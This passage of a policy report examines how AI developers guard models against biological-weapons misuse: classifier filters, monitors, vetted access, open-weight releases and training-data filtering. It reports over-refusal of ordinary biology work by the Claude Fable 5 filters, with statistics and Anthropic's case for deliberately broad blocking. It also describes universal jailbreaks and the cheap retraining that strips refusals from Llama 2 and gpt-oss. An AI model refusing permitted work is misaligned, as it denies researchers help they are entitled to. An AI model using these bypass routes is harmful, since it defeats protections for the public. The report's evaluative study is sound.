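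| Anthropic, second generation | One high-risk weakness found in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of harmless requests refused | About 1% |
| OpenAI, first stage | Caught 96% of biology-related content | 26% of flagged content was not about biology | Not given |
| OpenAI, second stage | Caught 84% of hazardous content in a hard test set | 35% of flagged content was not hazardous | Not given |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's first-generation figures come from a filter for chemical-weapons information, so they show what the method can do but not how well the biological filter on Claude Opus 4 performs.

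The second generation uses less compute because it fully examines only the exchanges that a first check flags. That check is a simple probe that reads the internal activity Claude already produces as it generates text, so it adds almost no compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier reads the request and the answer together. The United Nations University (UNU) puts the flagged share at about 5.5%. Sending only that share to the second stage would cut that stage's compute about 18-fold (1 ÷ 0.055). *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the system, reports a fortyfold total reduction, so the rest must come largely from a second-stage classifier that uses less compute per exchange.

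Anthropic created the new design to address failures of the old one. Participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses, had found one universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's later tests exposed two broad kinds of attack that still worked. Some of these attacks lowered the model's score on doctoral-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, which would make its help less reliable for an attacker. Other attacks reduced the model's performance less, and Anthropic expected attackers to find better ones.

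### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) divides biological content into three groups. The first is help with weapons that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. The second, "high risk dual use", is practical help with altering, growing or spreading a biological agent, even for a vaccine or treatment. The third is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests in the first group and to give no detailed, practical help with those in the second.

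The monitor then checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier flags content related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which assigns it to one of the three groups and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, knowing that it would also flag a lot of unrelated content. Checking that unrelated content takes extra computing time, but it blocks users only if the second stage also makes a mistake.

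Finally, automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seem to be trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban these users and tries to stop them from returning under other accounts. In extreme cases, it may notify the police. During two days of testing, it ran the testers' traffic through this process, and its staff banned every active tester. That is encouraging, but specialists attacking a system intensively are easier to notice than someone who asks one careful question a week.

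Account action matters because a user who keeps trying may eventually get past the other safeguards. On difficult prompts written by specialists, the model's training alone led it to respond safely 87.9% of the time. If the monitor's two stages together caught 80% of the remainder (0.96 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80), about 2.4% of such prompts would still get a hazardous response. A user who tried 50 of them would have about a 70% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70). This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low, because OpenAI tested each layer on different material and a disguise that defeats one layer may also defeat the next. The AI Lab Watch review *ChatGPT Agent* called the training and the monitor "moderately robust" and said sophisticated users might do better than the tests suggested.

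### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic began preparing stronger safeguards after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was still well below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. When Claude Opus 4 did clearly better again, the company applied ASL-3 without having established that the model required it. Some of its outside red-teamers, whom it did not name, said the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic assessed at the same time, improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

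Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. Instead, it extended the same kind of protection to a later model in the smaller Sonnet line, as its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes.

The evidence closest to the threshold came from Anthropic's small uplift trial, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer mistakes that would have caused the plan to fail.

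Anthropic's system card for the model reported that their average score was about two and a half times that of the internet-only group. This was well below the fivefold gain Anthropic had set as its threshold, but that offers little reassurance because, as Ho and Berg had pointed out, the threshold may have been impossible to reach.

The trial had limits besides its size. Participants did not have to carry out their plans, and Deloitte, which graded the plans, also advised Anthropic on which threats to worry about. If Deloitte's experts misjudged what stops real attackers, the same mistake could have affected both the choice of safeguards and the evidence that they were needed.

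Anthropic had tried to test laboratory work directly in a 2024 pilot with eight people. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many believed. The pilot was too small, and its procedures too basic, to show much about whether a beginner could manage the harder work that a weapon would require.

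### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High"

OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to designate ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology was also precautionary. The company defined "High" as being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It reasoned that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it without any single test showing a jump. NTI's *Risky Business* called the designation a significant step.

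Results on the standard question sets gave little reason to change the agent's status. The agent did no better than earlier models on SecureBio's virology questions. It scored higher on ProtocolQA than any earlier OpenAI model, but below the median expert. It also remained below the experts' consensus on Gryphon's tacit-knowledge questions.

Open-ended testing by specialists produced more worrying results. Eight people from SecureBio used a version of the agent without refusal training. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better when a task required finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favoured the agent. The sample was also so small that an agent with o3's 15% chance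 of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about one time in twenty.

Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours probing the agent. They found that it could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in one request, which earlier models did less well. Seven other experts, whom OpenAI did not name, spent three to five hours each on biological tasks. They thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that its errors could still set a moderately experienced person back by months. Signature Science, a contractor with expertise in national security and the life sciences, tested whether the agent could help design a new threat. Its experts found no significant advantage over existing resources and gave no "Critical" ratings.

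OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, who used a pre-release version of its AI agent with safeguards in place. Anthropic had removed the safeguards in its trial to see what its model could contribute. OpenAI's participants took two quizzes about creating biological agents, one with the AI agent and one without any language model. On one quiz, people averaged 50.5% with the AI agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

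OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, and the data support that narrow claim. Assuming the groups are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first quiz ranges from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. Even if the agent had no effect, the safeguards might be the reason, so the result is not evidence against the "High" designation.

The following month, OpenAI applied the same designation to the reasoning version of GPT-5, which brought the safeguards to a much more widely used product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the overall safety approach as similar to that for earlier models in the series.

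### Outside attempts to defeat the safeguards

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked 16 specialists with relevant doctorates to try to get past its protections. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk limits. OpenAI said it fixed the causes or decided on review that the content was allowable. The testers also reported 25 cases where the agent was too cautious about harmless biology.

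FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the defence relied heavily on one kind of monitoring. UK AISI, which had access to internal information that an ordinary attacker would not have, found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven and promised to give the institute the updated system for more testing. When the product launched, the evidence that the patches worked came from OpenAI.

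Some of the same testers also tested Anthropic's filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the second-generation filters. None of the three is a biosecurity organization. Testing whether a filter can be defeated mainly takes skill in attacking AI systems, though someone with biological expertise still has to judge whether the output is dangerous.

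### Who supplied what

Biosecurity organizations' influence was clearest in the companies' threat models, which describe who might misuse a model and at which steps it could help. Anthropic consulted specialists from Deloitte and SecureBio, and a wider group at a meeting the Frontier Model Forum organized. OpenAI worked with experts from SecureBio and elsewhere on an account of how an attack might proceed, then used it to write the categories for its monitor.

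| Part of the safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Anthropic, with Deloitte, SecureBio and others | OpenAI, with SecureBio and others |
| Rules for what to block | Anthropic; outside contribution in 2025 not known | OpenAI, informed by the threat model; individual authors not known |
| Examples | Mostly written by language models, with harmless material from contractors | Biology experts labelled the hard test cases; their employers are not known |
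| Design of the filter | Anthropic's research team, with a few outside co-authors | Presented as OpenAI's own |
| Attacks on the safeguards | Paid participants, UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI | Specialists with doctorates, UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, so both made universal jailbreaks their main concern. SecureBio advised both companies and may have given them this idea, although each company's staff could have reached it independently. If a few isolated answers are enough to help a capable attacker, both companies' defences have the same weakness. OpenAI did add a second scenario, raised by its experts, in which the model helps people who are already skilled.

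Anjali Gopal, who had moved from MIT to Anthropic, co-wrote the company's first classifier paper, but it is not known whether any of the rules reflect her earlier work. SecureBio developed BioTIER, a scheme for grading biological topics by hazard, but neither company credits it in describing its 2025 filters. The filters are the kind of technical safeguard NTI requested in 2023, but there is no documented link between them and that request.

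### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind took a similar precaution in August 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional safeguards. The company reported in the model card that the model had reached an early-warning level for CBRN help, which it sets below the actual threshold to give itself time to prepare. It said it was still assessing whether the model had reached the threshold.

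xAI's model card for Grok 4, published the same month, described filters that screen requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. A filter on requests alone is cheaper than one that also reads answers, but it has less to go on, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a hazardous reply. It is not known which outside specialists, if any, wrote the rules for either company's safeguards, or how many legitimate biologists they turn away.

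### The complaint from biologists

False refusals looked rare in Anthropic's figures, but an average over all users can hide a high rate for a few. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, one harmless request in a hundred concerns biology, and all the mistakes fall on those. The filter would then refuse 5% of harmless biology requests. The rate could be higher still for virologists, whose ordinary work most resembles what the filter is meant to block.

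Complaints grew in 2026. In April, SC Media reported that users of Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the filters flag ordinary work in structural biology, software development and cybersecurity teaching. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers, and Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without handing over to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

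This was a marked change from May 2025, when Anthropic had emphasized how narrow its filters were. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company said it had blocked so much on purpose. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and a precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build. A broad filter let everyone else use the model in the meantime. Biologists were the most affected, though they could still put their questions to the weaker model.

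Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from unnamed experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. In August it reported that the changes had cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Patients, students and doctors saw most of the improvement. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

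Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem. More training might stop a filter from mistakenly blocking a question about what a prion is. But a filter that blocks detailed help with growing a virus for a vaccine may be correctly applying the company's rules, because the same help could serve an attacker. OpenAI's "high risk dual use" category explicitly includes work on vaccines and treatments. Developers can help vaccine researchers without helping attackers only if they know who is asking.

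### Access for vetted biologists

Both companies planned from the start to give approved users wider access. In May 2025 Anthropic offered exemptions from some filters to vetted organizations that it already dealt with. It checked that an organization was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules in the past. It continued to monitor exempted users and could switch the filters back on. OpenAI was building a trusted-access programme for work such as biodefence, in which it would consider an applicant's biosafety controls, security and intended use. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block help with weapons.

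Anthropic later divided its most capable models along the same lines. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. By November it was offering Mythos 5.2 to researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, users must let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could deter drug companies with secrets to protect.

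Biosecurity groups had proposed similar controls. NTI had asked for limits on who could use a model, and Soice and colleagues had called for screening of all synthetic DNA orders. A DNA supplier can check both what a customer orders and who the customer is. Similarly, language model developers can use classifiers to check what a user is asking for and trusted access to check who the user is.

However, the developers check identity only when someone wants more than the standard product allows. Ordinary users are subject to filters and monitoring but not to similar vetting. This protects the privacy and convenience of millions of people who have no interest in pathogens, but it means relying on the classifiers to stop everyone else. Each company also sets its own criteria, so one may accept a researcher whom another rejects. The developers' practice closely matches NTI's request for access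 controls, though again there is no documented link between the two.

Vetting also favours established institutions. A large university can easily prove that it is legitimate and has security staff, but a start-up or a laboratory in a poorer country may find that harder, even if its work is just as beneficial. Anthropic has made some allowance for smaller groups. It invited researchers on rare diseases to apply for grants in 2026 and said that projects likely to trigger its biological filters might qualify for exemptions.

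## Open weights and training data: the advice of 2023 and the gpt-oss review of August 2025

Filters and identity checks protect the public only while the developer runs the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can avoid the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. In 2023, researchers at MIT and SecureBio proposed keeping the weights of highly capable models private and leaving the most hazardous biology out of the training data. Major companies continued to publish weights, and developers were slow to adopt data filtering and described it only in outline. The best record of how a developer weighed outside advice on these risks is for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

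### The Llama 2 experiment

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (October 2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues tested what happens to a model's safeguards after its weights become public. They used Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights, which Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Seventeen people questioned Meta's version side by side with a copy that outside developers had retrained to answer everything and the researchers had then trained further on virology papers.

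The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none did research in virology. They had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain a historical pandemic virus and use it as a weapon. The researchers picked a virus that probably would not spread today because most people have some immunity to it.

Participants had to state their pretended intentions openly. The researchers wanted to learn about future models, and they reasoned that one with excellent safeguards would refuse anyone who was plainly dangerous. They expected even Llama 2 to refuse if every request was blatantly malicious, so it could stand in for such a model.

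Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. Meta's version refused them almost every time, while the retrained version nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. All but one participant found the retrained version much more useful. Nobody gathered everything an attacker would need, although one person came very close. The models also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

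Gopal and colleagues estimated that the retraining that removed Llama 2's refusals had cost about $200, whereas training the model from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million in rented computing power. Their own extra training on virology cost about $20 and made no noticeable difference.

The experiment is good evidence that people can remove a developer's refusal training once a model's weights are released. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 was without that training, because participants could search the web throughout and no group worked with the web alone. Comparing the two copies shows the effect of the refusal training, but not how much either copy added to a search engine.

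The researchers had also drawn up a checklist of the information an attacker would need. When no participant found an item, the researchers asked the retrained model for it themselves and got it every time. But because they already knew what to ask and could recognize a correct answer, their test shows that the model contained the information, not that a beginner could have extracted it.

Gopal and colleagues accepted that existing models had arguably not reached the point where open release did more harm than good, but they were certain that future models would. They proposed changing liability law rather than banning open release. A developer that released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size that the model contributed to, whoever carried it out. Owners of nuclear power plants already bear a similar liability.

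Developers would also have to insure themselves. Insurers would charge more for models with greater biological ability, so developers would have a reason to pay outside evaluators for evidence that a model was safe. Most of the paper's authors were affiliated with SecureBio, which now sells such evaluations. One advantage of the scheme is that no regulator has to decide in advance which models are too dangerous. However, insurers would have to price an event with no precedent, and a severe pandemic could cost far more than any of them could pay. The proposal allowed for a cap on liability, which would leave the public to bear the rest of the loss.

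### The missing comparison group

The sharpest criticism came from *Propaganda or Science*, an essay by a writer using the name 1a3orn, which examined the evidence on biology behind a policy paper about open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. 1a3orn proposed that such evidence should show both that a model supplies information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to building a weapon. If materials and laboratory work make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model that removes the other 0.1% hardly changes the risk.

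1a3orn thought none of the cited evidence passed. 1a3orn noted that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the papers judged bad in the essay, and accused the funder of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Llama 2 experiment.

One of the experiment's authors, posting as "a g", accepted part of the criticism. The team had discussed including a comparison group with only a search engine but decided against it. The author agreed that without such a group, the paper could not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

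The author, a g, still defended the warning about future models, arguing that a language model is useful because it acts like a cheap expert who can answer follow-up questions, even if every fact it gives is already published. The author also asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. Sceptics who would not take that bet, the author said, needed to explain why weapons research should be different.

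The bet is a good reply to 1a3orn's first test but a weaker one to the second. Better advice could speed up a drug company's work at once because the company already has laboratories, staff and materials, but an attacker who lacked them would still be stuck. In reply, a g said that community laboratories and commercial services had made equipment easier to get, and that a senior student could answer many of the questions a beginner has in the laboratory. An experiment in which people only ask questions cannot show how far that is true.

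Much of the dispute came from mixing up current and future models. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, several people agreed that the evidence about existing models was poor, but pointed out that the policy paper had not proposed banning them. 1a3orn, who wrote the essay, admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, and added that advocates had also blurred it by making claims about models far in the future while asking for rules that would apply soon.

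In the same discussion, a SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers sometimes hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, so their public arguments can look weaker than their full case. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed based on secret evidence must be exceptionally open about everything else, and should pay informed opponents to check their work.

### Companies kept publishing weights

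Meta released Llama 3 with open weights in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, when it also reported that its own trial had found no significant uplift. By July 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had released strong open models (R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, respectively). OpenAI followed on August 5 with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

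These releases ran against the spirit of the 2023 advice, but it is hard to say that any of them broke it. Gopal and colleagues warned about future models without specifying which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release, so a company could agree with them and still maintain that its own model was safe to publish. No public reply to their paper from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot is known, so the outcome for those four counts as "not known" rather than "declined".

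There were also good reasons to release the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model came close to o3, one of the company's best closed models, on a test of realistic health conversations. OpenAI argued that open models could be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy often rule out a commercial service. But it acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or withdraw the model after release.

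### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI's staff described their safety testing in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper pointed out that developers of open models had recently tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those rates are of little use for judging a version that an attacker has altered. OpenAI had made the same point earlier, when it told the US agency NTIA that tests of open models should cover the ways a malicious party could modify them.

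OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b itself, assuming an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing, then to perform as well as possible in biology. Refusals fell almost to zero and the model kept its general abilities, so the main finding of the Llama 2 experiment still held two years later for a model with much newer safety training.

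OpenAI then compared the retrained model with human experts.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit-knowledge questions written with Gryphon | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Above the first, not above the second |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

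OpenAI created a new test, TroubleshootingBench, by asking scientists to write out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, with three questions on each about what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts took the test for comparison.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge questions and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "high" threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below the threshold too, even after a determined effort to retrain it.

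OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might, in a serious attempt to measure the worst case that went well beyond what Meta had reported for Llama 3. Poor retraining would make the model look safer than it is, so OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method.

### Advice accepted and refused

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and a one-hour meeting with its researchers. The early results they saw came from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way, not from gpt-oss.

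Together the reviewers submitted 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones. Some of the resulting changes affected the evidence itself. OpenAI added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that the model could not have seen in training, trained the model harder on that skill, and replaced an outdated version of SecureBio's virology test. Other changes mainly improved the reporting. For example, OpenAI separated wrong answers from refusals and explained how it had calculated the experts' scores.

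It also published its reasons for rejecting the three remaining urgent recommendations, which developers seldom do. Those reasons make the review especially informative.

The first recommendation was to use "best-of-N" on every test, where a model attempts each question several times and a selection process picks the most promising answer. If a model is right 20% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), so a good selector could raise its score considerably. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this work elsewhere and expected little further gain.

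The paper by Wallace and colleagues offers some support for that. They took the most common answer from many attempts and saw no improvement on the tacit-knowledge questions, the only biology test for which they report this. But when a model is usually wrong, its most common answer is likely to be wrong too, while a selector might still find the correct one. OpenAI reported trying the stronger method only in its cybersecurity tests.

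The second rejected recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for the "high" threshold, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said that removing the test would leave a major gap, because no other test provided the same safety signal. It added that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and had fallen short only on ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had dropped that test without replacing it, o3 would have beaten the experts on all the rest. The new TroubleshootingBench made the case for safety less dependent on a single test, since o3 missed the expert threshold there too. But both tests measure the ability to find faults in laboratory procedures, and both could give false reassurance if that skill matters less to an attacker than OpenAI assumes.

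The third concerned people who use more than one model. A closed model may be more capable but refuse the most dangerous requests, and an open model might supply what the closed model withholds. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to estimate how much gpt-oss could add in this way. OpenAI answered that its closed models rarely refused the questions in its tests, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the estimate would reveal little.

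That is a fair description of the tests, but harmless questions cannot show how much help an open model adds on requests that closed models refuse. The risk the reviewers raised therefore remained unmeasured. To measure it, OpenAI may have needed a different set of questions, which might have taken longer than the review allowed.

### What METR was not asked

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and published its own account of the review. According to METR, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth.

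These figures do not clearly match OpenAI's. METR wrote that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the entries in its summary table add up to eight. OpenAI's total of 22 may merge suggestions that several reviewers made, and the three urgent recommendations it declined are difficult to identify in METR's list. Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's would therefore not show how many recommendations SecureBio or Kang made, or how many of those OpenAI accepted.

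According to METR, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. They also had to concern catastrophic risk and improve either the tests or the attempt to bring out the model's full ability. A reviewer who thought the decision required a six-month laboratory study could not have recommended one under these rules.

METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or accidents caused by legitimate users. It gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the improved version, which could give others a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI had tested.

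In the sixth urgent recommendation, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached "high", including which expert scores the model would have to beat, and for the reasons behind those criteria. OpenAI first replied that it decided holistically, considering test results, possible threats and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

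Setting a threshold before a test prevents a company from changing it after seeing the result. Outsiders need to know the threshold to confirm that the company kept to it. The reviewers could help OpenAI measure gpt-oss more accurately, but they could not check that the measurements justified the conclusion.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions. It made one substantive change, removing a comparison of the thresholds in the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

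In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI received outside advice on its methods, changed some of its tests in response and explained its main decisions to reject recommendations. But it gave nobody outside the company a say in the release, so it adopted the Johns Hopkins center's advice on outside testing only in part.

### SecureBio's assessment of the model

SecureBio reviewed the method and also tested gpt-oss-120b for OpenAI, using question sets, longer design tasks, exercises for AI agents and open-ended questioning by its specialists. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the retrained model generally better than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison, but less reliable and thorough than o3.

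Wallace and colleagues report scores for the automated part, which used four SecureBio tests of virology, molecular biology, human pathogens and advanced biology. The retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five percentage points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. These scores put gpt-oss closer to o3 than SecureBio's overall judgement did. Specialists who question a model at length can notice shallow or inconsistent help that test questions don't reveal.

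The comparison with DeepSeek was not quite fair, because OpenAI had retrained its own model but not DeepSeek's, and an attacker could retrain either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they were underestimating what an attacker could do with rival models, so the real gap may have been smaller than three to five points.

### The argument from rival models

OpenAI argued that the release was safe because gpt-oss stayed below the "high" threshold and would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one rival open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The company said it relied more on this comparison than in its earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public.

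OpenAI began the review with DeepSeek's R1 as its main point of comparison, and SecureBio's tests showed gpt-oss slightly ahead of it. During the review, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both itself and concluded that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. SecureBio had finished its work by then, so OpenAI alone made the comparison that best supported the release.

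Even that comparison was mixed, because both versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rival models on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

The argument is sound for a single release. If an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, withholding gpt-oss would prevent little harm and would deprive everyone else of its benefits. But small increases add up if every developer reasons this way. Suppose each new open model scores four points higher than the best existing one, and its developer calls the difference insignificant. After five releases the top score has risen by 20 points, although no developer decided to raise it by more than four. Each release becomes part of the evidence for the next, and other companies can now cite gpt-oss.

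IAPS had made a similar objection to Anthropic's 2023 policy, but that policy at least excluded rival models from its baseline, which OpenAI's comparison did not.

A fixed limit would stop the process, because a model above it would count as too dangerous to release even if many rivals matched it. OpenAI has such a limit, its "high" threshold, so it did not rely on the comparison alone. But it kept the exact criteria private, and other developers can set a higher limit or none. METR's unanswered question about thresholds therefore applies to the whole series of open releases, including gpt-oss.

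### Leaving hazards out of the training data

A company that plans to publish a model's weights can still control what the model learns. In their June 2023 paper on the MIT classroom exercise, Soice and colleagues argued that a model cannot disclose or reason with information it lacks. They wanted experts to identify the publications most useful for causing mass death, and developers to remove those publications and related web pages from the training data.

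According to the paper's "preliminary assessment", removing under 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, from the training data would eliminate nearly all of the risk. Most of these publications would come from virology, with some from synthetic biology and bacteriology. The paper does not explain the basis for the figure or list the publications, so other researchers cannot check it.

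PubMed holds tens of millions of articles, so the one per cent limit would be a few hundred thousand papers, concentrated in a few fields. Soice and colleagues admitted that models would become less useful to scientists in those fields, but considered the models' contributions to science distant and theoretical. Biologists' complaints about Anthropic's filters in 2026 suggest that the loss has since become more concrete. Excluding data is also harder to reverse than filtering, because a developer can exempt a vetted virologist from a filter but would need to train a separate model to restore knowledge that it had left out.

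OpenAI reported filtering of this kind for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, less than a year after the proposal. It reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss to remove harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut several general biology datasets by about half. These measures have no documented link to the MIT paper, and OpenAI has not published a list of what it removed.

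The halving allowed a rough test of whether training a model on less biology makes it less capable in biology. OpenAI had not made the same cut for o4-mini, which otherwise performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it did not. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins", but were encouraged that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology.

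This result is weak evidence against the 2023 proposal. The two models differed in other ways, and halving a dataset is very different from removing selected papers. Scientific facts tend to appear in many places, so a model may learn most of them from half the material. Soice and colleagues wanted developers to remove every source of a few facts and keep almost everything else.

Two other studies published in August 2025 came closer to testing that idea. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic used a classifier to find text about weapons of mass destruction and trained models from scratch without it. It reported that filtering lowered the score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no clear loss on harmless tasks. Guessing would give 25%, so the 33% drop that Anthropic reported is a loss of 2.9 of the 8.7 points above guessing. Because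 even the unfiltered model scored only a little better than guessing, the effect on a frontier model is hard to predict.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers at UK AISI, tested whether the protection lasts after someone tampers with the model. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data and then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than models protected only by later safety training could withstand. Refusal training had failed under this kind of tampering in both Llama 2 and gpt-oss. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

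The same study found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for example through a search tool. Wallace and colleagues report that web access substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk. A model that can search the web may therefore recover some of what its developer left out of its training data, although the user or the model would have to find the right source and recognize its value.

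SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has also supplied lists of dangerous topics for filtering. It claims, in Mueller and Donoughe's review of its work in 2025, that the lists helped to shape several frontier models. Mueller and Donoughe say that this work reduces models' capacity for catastrophic misuse while preserving their benefits, but they give no measurements. The lists are unlikely to explain the filtering of gpt-oss, because OpenAI reused filters from a 2024 model. If SecureBio's claim is right, this is a clear case of a developer adopting the 2023 advice about two years later, with help from its original advocates.

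### BioTIER and the question of what to exclude

Soice and colleagues did not settle which knowledge was dangerous enough to remove. SecureBio offered an answer in July 2026 in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents 542 requests for biological information. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests and sorted them into three sets.

| Set | Requests | Recommended treatment |
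|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Exclude the topic from training data and refuse ordinary users |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Answer only verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Always answer |

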